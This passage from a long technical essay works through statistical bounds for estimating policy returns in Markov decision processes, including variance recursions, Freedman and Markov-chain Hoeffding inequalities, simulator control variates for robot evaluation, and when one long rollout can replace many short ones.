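Writing $\nu(s)$ for the variance from start state $s$ and separating the first step from the rest turns the sum into a recursion:

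$$\nu(s) = \gamma^2\left[\sigma^2(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, \nu(s')\right].$$

Matthew Sobel published this recursion in 1982. It has the same form as the equation for $V$, with $\gamma^2\sigma^2$ in place of the reward and $\gamma^2$ in place of the discount factor, so a program that computes $V$ can compute $\nu$ in a second pass. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) gives a short proof. *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Brunskill, 2015) proves the undiscounted version for a fixed number of steps, which also holds when the transition probabilities and rewards change from step to step. For the machine over 1,000 steps, the undiscounted version gives a variance of 2,234 from a known start. The coin toss for the start state adds 6, and the total of 2,240 matches the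 closed formula.

Noisy rewards add to the variance of the return. On the noisy machine, each working step adds 1. The machine works for 500 steps on average, so the variance rises from 2,240 to 2,740.

### Why every step can't be the worst case

A quantity confined to an interval of width $R$ has a variance of at most $R^2/4$, which it reaches if it takes the two extreme values with equal probability. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the discounted return lies between 0 and 100, so its variance is at most 2,500. By the identity, the weighted sum of one-step variances is also at most 2,500.

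Bounding each step separately gives a much looser bound. The value of the next state also lies between 0 and 100, so each one-step variance could be as high as 2,500. Multiplying this by the total weight of 49.3 gives about 123,000, which is 49 times the bound from the range alone.

That total is impossible because a step with a variance of 2,500 leaves no uncertainty about later rewards. A one-step variance reaches 2,500 only if the next state is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability. Every later reward is then certain to be 1 if that state is worth 100, and 0 if it is worth 0.

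This fact saves a factor of the horizon in proofs about learning. Usually, a planner lacks the transition probabilities but has a simulator that can draw a next state from any state and action. The planner draws $n$ samples for each state and action, estimates the probabilities and computes the values from them. For a fixed policy, its error in the value of a state is roughly the sum of the errors at each later step. With discounting, about $m = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps matter.

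With Hoeffding's inequality, the proof allows an error of order $m/\sqrt{n}$ at each step, so the total is of order $m^2/\sqrt{n}$. With Bernstein's inequality, the error at state $s$ is of order $\sigma(s)/\sqrt{n}$ once $n$ is large. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the limit on the summed variances then give

$$\sum_{t} \frac{\sigma(S_t)}{\sqrt{n}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{m \sum_t \sigma^2(S_t)}{n}} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{m \cdot m^2}{n}} = \frac{m^{3/2}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

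where the sums run over the first $m$ steps and the variances stand for their averages over rollouts. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the planner needs of the order of $m^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples instead of $m^4/\varepsilon^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that is a factor of 100, apart from constants.

*PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) illustrates the saving with a two-state system whose rewarding state rarely ends. Suppose a machine breaks with probability 0.005 per step and almost never starts working again. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.001 in the breakdown probability changes the value of the working state by about 4.4. Estimating that value to within 2 with 95% confidence takes about 9 million observed steps according to Hoeffding's inequality, but only about 190,000 according to Bernstein's. Bernstein's inequality gives the smaller number because it uses the variance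 of each observation, which is about 0.005 when breakdowns are this rare, while Hoeffding's allows for the worst case of 0.25.

Before 2012, the best upper bound for this kind of planner grew with the fourth power of the horizon $m$, and the best lower bound grew with the second. Azar and colleagues improved both bounds so that each grew with the third power. Dann and Brunskill made a similar improvement for learning in episodes of $T$ steps. Their bound on the number of episodes grows with $T^2$, while earlier bounds grew with at least $T^3$.

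Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, found gaps in the proof of a 2013 version of the lower limit. They proved a new lower limit for planners that fix their sample sizes in advance, and an upper limit that matches it up to a constant factor at every useful tolerance. But the constants are too large for planning a test. For a system with two states and one action, at $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of 2, their theorem requires about 2.2 billion samples from each state. The span bound required about 400,000 steps of direct rollouts for the same tolerance, though it covered only one start state and assumed a known span.

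A small variance can also help a program that learns while it acts. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) gives an upper bound on the reward such a program loses while learning. The bound's leading term grows with the square root of the accumulated variance, so the bound is smaller when the environment is nearly deterministic.

### Freedman's inequality

David Freedman published a version of Bernstein's inequality for martingales in 1975. Suppose that no martingale difference $D_t$ exceeds $b$ in size, and let $A_T$ be the sum of their variances, each given the past. Then for any $\varepsilon$ and $v$

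$$\Pr\left( \left|\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D_t\right| \ge \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ A_T \le v \right) \le 2\exp\left( -\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2v + \tfrac{2}{3} b\varepsilon} \right).$$

The proof follows the one for Azuma–Hoeffding but uses a sharper limit on the exponential. A surprise of variance $s^2$ that never exceeds $b$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\, e^{\lambda D} \le \exp\left( s^2\, \frac{e^{\lambda b} - 1 - \lambda b}{b^2} \right),$$

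so a step with a large but unlikely surprise contributes little.

Sayedana and colleagues prove that $\sigma(s)$ never exceeds $K$, but they use the one-step variances only in their limit theorems. For one discounted return at $\gamma = 0.99$, Freedman's inequality with $v = 102.5$ and $b = 4.28$ gives a bound of ±33 around the expected return from the actual start state, compared with ±82 using $K$ and ±46 using $H/2$. For an undiscounted return over 1,000 steps, Freedman's inequality gives ±134, compared with ±215 using $H/2$.

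The surprises of $n$ independent rollouts again form one long martingale. If $v$ limits the accumulated variance per rollout, the average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the expected return with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

$$n \ge \left( \frac{2v}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{2b}{3\varepsilon} \right) \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

| Bound | What the engineer must know | Rollouts for ε = 20, δ = 0.05 |
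|---|---|---|
| Azuma–Hoeffding with $K$ | the largest deviation, 4.5 | 374 |
| Azuma–Hoeffding with $H/2$ | the span, 5 | 116 |
| Freedman | the largest deviation, 4.5, and the accumulated variance, 2,250 | 43 |

The figure of 2,250 allows 2.25 for each of the 1,000 steps. The exact variance of 2,240 would give 42 rollouts.

Bernstein's inequality for independent returns has the same form and needs 103 rollouts. The two variance terms are almost identical, so nearly all of the difference comes from $b$, which is 500 for a whole return and 4.5 for one step. With the smaller $b$, the second term adds less than one rollout. The normal interval still needs only 22 rollouts, mainly because an exponential bound overestimates the tail probabilities of a normal distribution.

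Splitting the return into steps doesn't help for the machine that can jam, because its largest surprise is nearly 480, almost as large as the distance from the mean to either end of the return's range. Freedman's inequality and Bernstein's both require a little over 100 rollouts. The variance still matters a great deal, since the span bound would require about a million.

### What an evaluator would have to know

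As with the span, an upper limit on the one-step variances is enough, but it has to come from knowledge of the system. Knowing only the span doesn't help, because a one-step variance can then be as large as $H^2/4$. For the machine, this limit is 6.25, and Freedman's inequality gives 116 rollouts, the same as the span bound. The count falls to 43 if the engineer also knows that the probability of leaving either state is at most 0.1.

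The accumulated variance $A_T$ can also differ between rollouts. The machine's two states have the same one-step variance, but this would change if the repair probability were 0.3. The states would then differ in value by 2.5, and the one-step variance would be 0.56 when the machine works and 1.31 when it is broken. The machine would work three-quarters of the time, so the one-step variance would average 0.75. The identity gives only this average, and a rollout in which the machine is broken for many steps accumulates more. The engineer can use 1.31 for every step, which makes $v$ 75% larger than necessary, or set a lower $v$ and reserve part of $\delta$ for the chance that a rollout's accumulated variance exceeds it.

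Gaffke's interval needs about 100 rollouts but no knowledge of how the machine works. Using that knowledge reduces the number of rollouts by a little over half. The reduction would be larger for a system whose returns vary even less compared with their range.

### Making each rollout vary less

The number of rollouts needed is roughly proportional to the variance, so an engineer can also save rollouts by lowering the variance. Some choices raise it unnecessarily. For instance, an engineer can avoid truncating a discounted return by stopping each rollout with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step and adding up the undiscounted rewards. This gives the same expected value, but *An inequality for variances of the discounted rewards* (2009) proves that the variance is larger than with ordinary discounting. For the machine at $\gamma = 0.99$, with a coin toss deciding the start, the variance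 is about 2,690 instead of 108. The stopped rollouts last only 100 steps on average, but it takes about 25 of them, or 2,500 steps, to match one discounted rollout of 688 steps.

A control variate is a quantity that varies together with the return and has a known mean. Subtracting its deviation from that mean removes some of the variation and leaves the expected value unchanged. With an approximate value function $\hat V$, the engineer can use the surprises themselves as a control variate and replace each return by

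$$G_T - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left( \hat V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[\hat V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t\right] \right).$$

The subtracted terms average to zero even if $\hat V$ is poor. If $\hat V$ is exact, they cancel all the randomness after the start state. Otherwise, the remaining variance comes from the error $V - \hat V$, and the identity above gives its size. For the machine, only the difference in value between the two states matters, and this difference is 5 for most of the rollout. If an engineer guesses 4, the error is 1 and one twenty-fifth of the variance remains. Any guess between 0 and 10 reduces the variance, and a guess above 10 increases it.

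The correction also requires the expected value of $\hat V$ at the next state, which depends on the transition probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong, the corrected returns can be very misleading. Suppose the engineer applies the new machine's exact value function and probabilities to the worn machine, which breaks down with probability 0.12. Every rollout from a working start then has a corrected return of 502.5, and every rollout from a broken start has one of 497.5, regardless of what happens during the rollout. The results average about 500 with hardly any spread, but the worn machine's true expected return is about 455.

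It is safer to correct only for randomness whose probabilities the engineer controls or can look up, such as the policy's random choice of action or the shuffling of cards in a game.

The start state also adds randomness, and the engineer can often control it. The variance of the return is the average variance among rollouts from the same start state plus the variance of the expected return across start states. Stratified sampling removes the second part by giving each kind of start state a share of the rollouts equal to its probability. For the machine over 1,000 steps, that part is only 6 of a total variance of 2,240. Over five steps it is 62% of the variance, so stratifying lets the engineer use fewer than half as many rollouts.

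The interval must account for the stratification, because the ordinary sample variance still includes the differences between starts. A simple solution for the machine is to run the rollouts in pairs, one from a working start and one from a broken start. The pair averages are independent and have the same distribution, so any interval for independent returns applies to them.

### Pairing real rollouts with simulated ones

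A simulator can serve as a control variate when the real system's probabilities are unknown. The engineer runs $n$ real rollouts, repeats each one in simulation under the same conditions, and adds $N$ simulated rollouts under other conditions from the same distribution. The average of all the simulated scores shows whether the $n$ conditions were unusually easy or hard. If the real and simulated scores have correlation $\rho$, the best correction reduces the variance of the average real score to

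$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right).$$

With many simulated rollouts, the engineer needs only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the real rollouts otherwise required, where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real returns. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of real rollouts by a quarter, and a correlation of 0.71 halves it. The simulator's average score can be wrong by any amount, because a constant error cancels out.

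The simulator can only account for variation that it shares with the real system. Simulated breakdowns of the machine happen at different times from the real ones, so a real and a simulated return share only the start state. Pairing them would therefore save almost nothing over 1,000 steps. Over five steps, the correlation between one real and one simulated return is 0.62, which saves up to 39% of the real rollouts. If the engineer averages many simulated returns for each start state, the correlation rises to 0.79 and the saving to 62%, the same as with stratification.

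*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* tests pairing on a real robot arm that picks up kitchen objects. The policies are a diffusion policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and π0, a general-purpose robot model that the researchers fine-tuned on seven objects. For each real starting position, the simulated score is an average over 20 positions within a small square around it. The method, SureSim, subtracts the full difference between the simulated averages instead of fitting the best coefficient. The table shows the results with 60 paired trials, averaged over 100 random selections of the data.

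| Policy and test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The benefit is smaller than you would expect from the drop in variance. In the first test, the variance fell by 48%, which would narrow an interval based on the normal distribution by about 28% if the number of simulations were unlimited. With 700 extra simulations, the 90% interval narrowed by only 14%, from 0.187 to 0.16. This is partly because SureSim uses a betting interval and has to allow for a much wider range of corrected scores than the original 0 to 1.

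In the third test, π0 had an average score of 98%, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. Subtracting the simulated scores doubled the variance. When real and simulated scores have equal variance, full subtraction reduces the variance only if their correlation exceeds 0.5. An engineer can estimate the correlation from a small paired sample before running thousands of simulations, although the estimate will be uncertain.

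Fitting the coefficient avoids the doubling but can make the interval too narrow. The same study tested a 2025 control-variate method that estimates the best coefficient and the remaining variance from the paired trials and applies Chebyshev's inequality. On artificial data with a known mean, the method's coverage fell below the target at the lower confidence levels as the number of simulations grew. This happened in exactly the cases where its intervals were narrower than SureSim's, which kept their coverage throughout. Chebyshev's inequality requires a true upper limit on the variance, and an estimate from a small sample may be too low.

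Rollouts recorded under a different policy are harder to reuse because each return needs a weight. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives this weight as the product of the ratios between the two policies' action probabilities at every step. The variance of this product usually grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the ratios are independent and each has a mean square of 1.1, the mean square of the weight is about 14,000 after 100 steps.

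## When can one long rollout replace many short ones?

For the machine that works half the time, one rollout of 100,000 steps is about as good as a hundred rollouts of 1,000 steps. Either way, the engineer's estimate of the long-run average reward $J$ has a standard deviation of 0.0047 if a coin toss decides each start state. If the effect of the start state fades slowly, the rollouts need to be longer. If it never fades, a single rollout of any length can miss most of what the policy does.

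### The average-reward equation

Over an unlimited number of steps, the total expected reward from any state is usually infinite, so it can't serve as the state's value. The average-reward setting instead uses the expected surplus over the long-run average. If the state fixes the reward $r(s)$, this value function satisfies

$$J + V(s) = r(s) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\right].$$

The equation determines only the differences between values, because adding the same constant to every $V(s)$ leaves the equation unchanged. For a working machine, the equation is $0.5 + V_w = 1 + 0.9V_w + 0.1V_b$, which gives $V_w - V_b = 5$, the same span as in a long finite rollout.

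Adding up the equation along a rollout gives

$$G_T = TJ + V(S_0) - V(S_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left( V(S_t) - \mathbb{E}[V(S_t) \mid S_{t-1}] \right).$$

The terms in the sum are martingale differences of size at most $K$, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits their total. The two end values differ by at most $H$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

$$\left|G_T - TJ\right| \le K\sqrt{2T\ln(2/\delta)} + H .$$

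This is the average-reward theorem of Sayedana and colleagues. For 1,000 steps of the machine, it gives ±392, or ±220 if $H/2$ replaces $K$ under the root. The end term $H$ doesn't grow with $T$, so the error in the average reward per step shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Sayedana and colleagues also prove that the average reward of a single rollout converges to $J$ with probability 1 for any policy that satisfies the equation with the same $J$ in every state.

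### How fast a chain forgets its start

The mixing time is the number of steps after which the distribution of the chain's state barely depends on where it started. A common definition counts the steps until the total variation distance between this distribution and the long-run distribution is at most 1/4 from every starting state. After $t$ steps from a known state, the machine's distance is $0.5 \times 0.8^t$, so its mixing time is 4 steps. If the switching probability were 0.01, the distance would be $0.5 \times 0.98^t$ and the mixing time 35 steps. A stricter threshold of 0.01 raises these mixing times to 18 and 194 steps.

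The spectral gap measures the same speed without a threshold. If a function of the state has long-run mean zero, replacing it by its expected value one step later multiplies its root-mean-square size by at most $\lambda$, and the spectral gap is $1-\lambda$. For the machine, the function that is +1 when it works and −1 when it is broken has expected value $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ one step after a working state, so $\lambda = 0.8$ and the gap is 0.2.

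A chain is reversible if it looks statistically the same when run backwards. Every two-state chain that can move both ways is reversible. For a reversible chain, $\lambda$ is the second-largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the transition matrix. The relaxation time, which is the reciprocal of the gap, is 5 steps for the machine and 50 for the slow version.

### Hoeffding's inequality for Markov chains

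Suppose that rewards lie in an interval of length $R_{\max}$ and the start state comes from the long-run distribution. Then

$$\Pr\left(\left|G_T - TJ\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2\exp\left( -\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}\cdot\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{T R_{\max}^2} \right).$$

This is Hoeffding's inequality for $T$ independent rewards, with $T$ replaced by a smaller number, $T(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, called the effective sample size. A thousand steps of the machine give the same bound as $1{,}000/9$, or about 111, independent rewards, and a thousand steps of the slow machine give the same bound as only about 10.

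| Bound on one return, 1,000 steps | Switching probability 0.1 | Switching probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average-reward theorem with $K$ | ±392 | ±4,302 |
| The same with $H/2$ under the root | ±220 | ±2,197 |
| Spectral gap | ±129 | ±427 |
| Normal approximation | ±93 | ±301 |

Every return lies between 0 and 1,000, so only the last two rows rule out any values for the slow machine. The bounds based on $V$ allow for a large surprise at every step, but the slow machine switches only about ten times in 1,000 steps. Freedman's inequality also accounts for how rare large surprises are, and it gives ±134 for the original machine.

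The two bounds differ even more in the number of steps they require. To estimate $J$ to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, the spectral bound requires one rollout of 41,500 steps for the original machine and 456,500 for the slow one. The bound with $H/2$ requires about 116,000 and 11.5 million. Making switching ten times rarer therefore multiplies the required steps by about 10 under the spectral bound and 100 under the bound with $H/2$.

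### From León and Perron to a short proof

David Gillman published the first inequality of this type in 1993, for reversible chains with finitely many states. In 2004, León and Perron found the factor $(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$ for the same kind of chain. They showed that, for a given long-run mean and $\lambda$, the worst case is a two-state chain. *Hoeffding's Inequalities for Geometrically Ergodic Markov Chains on General State Space* (Miasojedow, 2012) extended the result to infinite state spaces and to chains that aren't reversible.

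These versions use the same reward function at every step. *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning* (Fan, Jiang and Sun, 2018) lets the function change from step to step, so the inequality applies to discounted returns. For the machine at $\gamma = 0.99$, it gives ±29 around 50, compared with the earlier bounds of ±82 with $K$, ±46 with $H/2$ and ±33 with Freedman's inequality.

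Kachaiev (2026), in *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, gives a much shorter proof of the same result. As in Hoeffding's original argument, the task is to limit the mean of $e^{\theta G_T}$ for any number $\theta$. Kachaiev compares the real chain with a lazy chain that keeps its current state with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise draws a new state from the long-run distribution. The real chain's transition operator $P$, which turns a function of the state into its expected value one step later, factors as

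$$P = Q^{1/2}\, C\, Q^{1/2},$$

where $Q$ is the lazy chain's operator and $C$ never increases the root-mean-square size of a function. Dropping $C$ can therefore only raise the bound. What remains is a product of $T$ factors, one for each step, that involve only the lazy chain. A convexity argument then replaces each reward by a coin toss between its smallest and largest values, and Hoeffding's bound for a single coin toss shows that each factor is at most

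$$\exp\left(\theta J + \frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{\theta^2 R_{\max}^2}{8}\right).$$

The rest of the proof is the same as for independent rewards. It avoids the comparison with a two-state chain and the limiting arguments used in earlier proofs.

The machine is a lazy chain because it has a hidden reset with probability 0.2 per step. Fan and colleagues use a chain of this kind to show that no factor smaller than $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ can work in general, because the variance of the total grows at exactly that rate. For the machine the factor is 9, which also appears in the closed formula for its variance. The exponential bound accounts for the remaining difference between ±129 and ±93.

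### Starts, alternation and unusual rewards

The inequality assumes that the rollout starts from the long-run distribution. For any other start, Fan and colleagues multiply the failure probability by the largest ratio of a state's starting probability to its long-run probability. If the rollout always starts in the working state, which has a long-run probability of 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the bound widens from ±129 to ±140. For a system that has a million states, all equally likely in the long run, and always starts in the same one, the ratio would be a million. The bound would be only about 2.2 times wider, because the ratio affects the width only through its logarithm.

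A chain can also have a small spectral gap because it alternates. If the machine switched with probability 0.9, the second eigenvalue would be −0.8 and $\lambda$ would again be 0.8, but a working step would usually follow a broken one, so high and low rewards would cancel quickly. When the reward function stays the same, Fan and colleagues replace $\lambda$ with the largest eigenvalue below 1, or with zero if that eigenvalue is negative. (A chain that isn't reversible needs a related quantity.) For the alternating machine this gives ±43, the same as for independent coin tosses, although the actual 95% spread is only about ±10.

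The rewards must be bounded. Fan and colleagues prove that if rewards follow a normal distribution instead of having a fixed range, no constant is large enough to make an inequality of this form hold for every lazy chain's total. A lazy chain can stay in a state with an extreme reward and collect it several times in a row, which makes extreme totals too likely.

The factor also ignores how variable the rewards are. For example, a more reliable machine might break with probability 0.002 per step and start working again with probability 0.198. It still has $\lambda = 0.8$, but it is broken only 1% of the time. With 97.5% confidence, the standard inequality limits the broken steps in a 1,000-step rollout to 139, although the expected number is 10. Miasojedow, following León and Perron, gives a sharper formula that depends on the long-run mean and lowers the limit to about 52.

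Bernstein-type inequalities for Markov chains make a similar saving by using the variance of the reward. Paul Lezaud and Daniel Paulin both published versions for general state spaces, but Fan and colleagues found gaps in those proofs. They assume that an operator's size equals its largest eigenvalue, which holds for finitely many states but may fail for infinitely many. A Bernstein-type inequality would not improve the leading term for the original machine, because its reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and so has the largest possible variance.

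### Slow mixing that doesn't matter, and slow mixing that does

Mixing time describes how the chain moves between states and does not depend on their rewards. If every state has the same reward, $V$ is constant and $K$ and $H$ are both zero, so every rollout has the same return even if the chain takes a million steps to mix.

In a less extreme case, suppose the machine has an indicator lamp that changes colour with probability 0.0001 per step and affects nothing else. If the state includes the lamp's colour, $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9998, and the spectral bound for 1,000 steps widens from ±129 to ±4,294. This can mislead an evaluator, because the machine's returns haven't changed. The bound with $H/2$ is still ±220. An engineer who knows that the lamp is irrelevant can remove it from the state, but the irrelevant parts of a robot's state are much harder to identify.

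Chen, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition*, point out that a common assumption, uniform ergodicity, requires that a chain can jump almost anywhere in its state space within a few steps. Vehicles and robot arms move continuously, so they rarely satisfy it. The deterministic robot simulators that researchers often use to test reinforcement learning don't satisfy it under a deterministic policy.

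For example, suppose a controller halves a robot arm's distance from its target at every step. The arm gets ever closer but never arrives, so the total variation distance between its position and the long-run position, exactly on the target, stays at 1. By that measure the arm never mixes. But if each step's reward falls by 1 for every metre of distance, two rollouts that start one metre apart on the same side of the target differ in total reward by at most $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$, because the gap between them halves at every step. When the reward changes gradually with the state, as it does here, the states only need to get close to each other for the starting position to stop mattering. Chen and colleagues prove versions of Hoeffding's inequality for such cases, using a measure of distance suited to the reward function.

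One long rollout cannot replace many short ones if the start of a rollout permanently affects its reward. Suppose a robot policy chooses one of two grips with equal probability at the start of each rollout and keeps it throughout. Gripping objects from the left earns 0.8 per step, and gripping them from the right earns 0.2. The expected average reward is 0.5, but a single rollout gives 0.8 or 0.2, whatever its length. An interval computed from the steps of that rollout would shrink around one of those values instead of 0.5. When the state includes the choice of grip, $\lambda = 1$, so there is no spectral gap, and the average-reward equation has no solution with a single $J$.

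Only restarts help here. With six rollouts, the chance of seeing only one of the two habits falls to 3%. Estimating the expected average reward to within 0.02 takes about 865 rollouts by the normal approximation, and making them longer wouldn't reduce the number needed.

### A diameter bound that fails

The bounds with $K$ and $H$ require knowledge of $V$. In their 2024 preprint, Sayedana and colleagues avoid this by using their claim that $H \le D R_{\max}$ for every policy that satisfies the average-reward equation, where $D$ is the diameter of an environment in which every state is reachable from every other. The bound on the return becomes

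$$\left|G_T - TJ\right| \le D R_{\max}\sqrt{2T\ln(2/\delta)} + D R_{\max}.$$

The proof correctly bounds the span by $R_{\max}$ times the policy's own longest expected travel time between two states, but then replaces that time with $D$, which uses the fastest policy for each pair of states.

The slow machine with a button that switches its state at once gives a counterexample. Its diameter is 1, so for a rollout of 100 steps with $\delta = 0.05$, the stated bound is

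$$\sqrt{200 \times 3.689} + 1 = 28.2 .$$

Under the maintenance policy, which never presses the button, the machine stays in its first state for the whole rollout with probability $0.99^{99}$, or 0.37. The return is then 0 or 100, each 50 away from $TJ = 50$. Some rollouts with a few switches also fall outside the stated bound, bringing the total to about 62% of returns, although only 5% should.

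The inequality does hold for optimal policies. From a bad state, an optimal policy does at least as well as taking the fastest route to a good state and then continuing as usual. That route takes at most $D$ steps on average and loses at most $J$ per step compared with the long-run average, so the values differ by at most $DJ$, which is no more than $D R_{\max}$. In the example, the optimal policy presses the button only when the machine is broken. Its long-run average reward and span are both 0.99, just below the limit of 1. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* states the inequality only for the span of an optimal policy.

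Replacing $D$ with the maintenance policy's own longest expected trip, 100 steps, gives a valid bound, but at ±2,816 it is too wide to be useful. The theorem with $K$ and $H$ doesn't depend on the faulty step.

### Estimating the mixing from one path

An engineer who doesn't know $\lambda$ can try to estimate the effect of mixing from the rollout itself. One method uses the correlations between rewards. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ steps apart and $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of a single reward, the average reward over a long rollout has a variance of about

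$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{T}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho_k\right).$$

For the machine, $\rho_k = 0.8^k$ and the bracket equals 9, so this method gives the same effective sample size as the spectral gap. In general the result can differ, because these correlations depend on the reward function. The indicator lamp, for instance, would not affect them. The engineer has to stop the sum at some $k$, because estimated correlations at long delays are mostly noise.

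A simpler method is to cut the rollout into blocks and treat the block totals as independent returns. In a 100,000-step rollout of the machine, the totals of neighbouring 1,000-step blocks have a correlation of only 0.002, so a $t$ interval for the hundred totals is reasonable. Blocks that are too short make the interval too narrow. With ten-step blocks, the interval would be 22% too narrow for the original machine and less than a third of the correct width for the slow one.

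Both methods can fail without warning. Suppose the machine has a fault that occurs with probability 0.00001 per step, stops all work and lasts 100,000 steps on average. In the long run the fault is present half the time, so $J$ is 0.25. A rollout of 10,000 steps that begins without the fault has a 90% chance of not including it. The rewards then look like those of a machine without such a fault, and the engineer gets an interval of about ±0.03 around an average near 0.5.

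No analysis of that rollout could reveal the mistake, because a machine that can't develop the fault would produce the same data. By the rule of three, 10,000 steps without a fault rule out only fault probabilities above about 0.0003 per step. Restarts help little if they all begin without the fault, since ten rollouts of 10,000 steps would still miss it 37% of the time. To see the fault reliably without running much longer, the engineer would have to start some rollouts with it present, which requires already knowing about it.

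A guarantee therefore requires outside knowledge of how quickly the system mixes. An upper bound on $\lambda$ is enough, because, as Kachaiev notes, the inequality remains valid if $\lambda$ is replaced by any larger number below 1. For a reversible chain, a known reset with probability at least $p$ per step gives such a bound, because $\lambda \le 1-p$. The machine's reset gives exactly 0.8. A reset also limits the span, but the spectral bound requires fewer steps than the span bound, about 25 times fewer for the slow machine, where $p = 0.02$.

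The gap matters for more than the average reward. *Markov Chain Convergence in Kernel-Induced Geometry* (Kachaiev, Brogat-Motte and colleagues, 2026) bounds the difference between the states visited in one rollout and the long-run distribution as a whole, measured by comparing averages over a large class of functions. The main error term again shrinks like the square root of the relaxation time divided by the number of steps. In many cases where starting states are not drawn from the long-run distribution, this affects only a smaller term.

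### Dividing a budget of steps

Suppose the engineer can run 100,000 steps and wants to estimate the long-run average reward. If every rollout begins with a working machine, each one collects slightly too much reward, about 2.5 extra for the original machine and 25 for the slow one if the rollout is much longer than the mixing time. Averaging more rollouts doesn't remove this bias. The table shows the bias and the standard deviation of the estimated reward per step. For the policy with two habits, the target is the expected average reward of 0.5.

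| Rollouts × steps | Bias, switching 0.1 | Standard deviation | Bias, switching 0.01 | Standard deviation | Two habits, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100,000 | 0.000025 | 0.0047 | 0.00025 | 0.0157 | 0.30 |
| 10 × 10,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0047 | 0.0025 | 0.0157 | 0.095 |
| 100 × 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0047 | 0.025 | 0.0151 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 × 100 | 0.025 | 0.0046 | 0.217 | 0.0097 | 0.0095 |

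Short rollouts mainly add bias for both machines, but they are the only way to reduce the error for the policy with two habits. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of system they have can start with about ten long rollouts. This hardly changes the accuracy for either machine, and if the policy has two habits, there is only a 0.2% chance that all ten rollouts show the same one. If the rollouts' averages differ by far more than the variation within each rollout would suggest, the engineer should switch to more, shorter rollouts.

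With independent rollouts, the engineer also doesn't need to estimate the mixing, because a $t$ interval can be computed from the ten averages. This interval is about 15% wider than a normal interval with known variance, and with five rollouts it would be 42% wider.

Discarding the first steps of each rollout reduces the bias. Dropping 20 of 1,000 steps makes the bias about 85 times smaller for the original machine. The slow machine needs a much longer warm-up. Dropping 200 steps makes its bias about 45 times smaller but discards a fifth of the steps.

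If the engineer instead wants the expected return of a 1,000-step task that always begins with a working machine, each rollout should be exactly 1,000 steps long. The effect of the starting state, previously counted as bias, is now part of the expected return, which is 502.5 for the original machine and 525 for the slow one. A long rollout would give an estimate of about 500 for both, and for the slow machine that error of 25 alone exceeds a tolerance of 20.

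Restarts can also take time, for instance when someone has to put objects back in place. Suppose each restart takes as long as $c$ steps. Let $A$ be the variance between rollouts that remains however long they are, and let $B/T$ be the variance that averages out within a rollout of $T$ steps. With $n$ rollouts, the variance of the estimate is $(A + B/T)/n$ and the total cost is $n(T+c)$. If the start bias is negligible, the best length is

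$$T = \sqrt{\frac{cB}{A}} .$$

The machine has $B = 2.25$ and $A = 0$, so by the formula a single rollout of unlimited length is best. Now suppose the policy also has two equally likely habits that earn an average of 0.49 and 0.51 per step, which makes $A = 0.0001$. If a restart takes as long as 1,000 steps, the best length is about 4,700 steps. If the habits instead earn 0.2 and 0.8, with the same $B$, the best length falls to about 160 steps, even though more than four-fifths of the time is then spent on restarts.

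## Can an evaluation stop as soon as the answer looks clear?

An evaluation can stop as soon as the answer looks clear if it uses an interval whose guarantee holds however often the engineer checks the results. An interval for a sample size chosen in advance loses its guarantee if the engineer uses the results to decide when to stop, for example by stopping after ten rollouts because the interval for the expected return already excludes 450. The best intervals that allow repeated checks need only about a quarter more rollouts than one for a fixed sample size.

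### What each extra look costs

Suppose the engineer knows that one return has a standard deviation of 47.3 and computes the usual 95% interval, the average plus or minus $1.96 \times 47.3/\sqrt{n}$, after every rollout. At any single $n$, this interval misses the expected return of 500 in about 5% of evaluations. The chance that it has missed at least once is 8% after two rollouts, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred. This chance keeps growing, but each additional rollout adds less than 5% because successive averages share most of their data.

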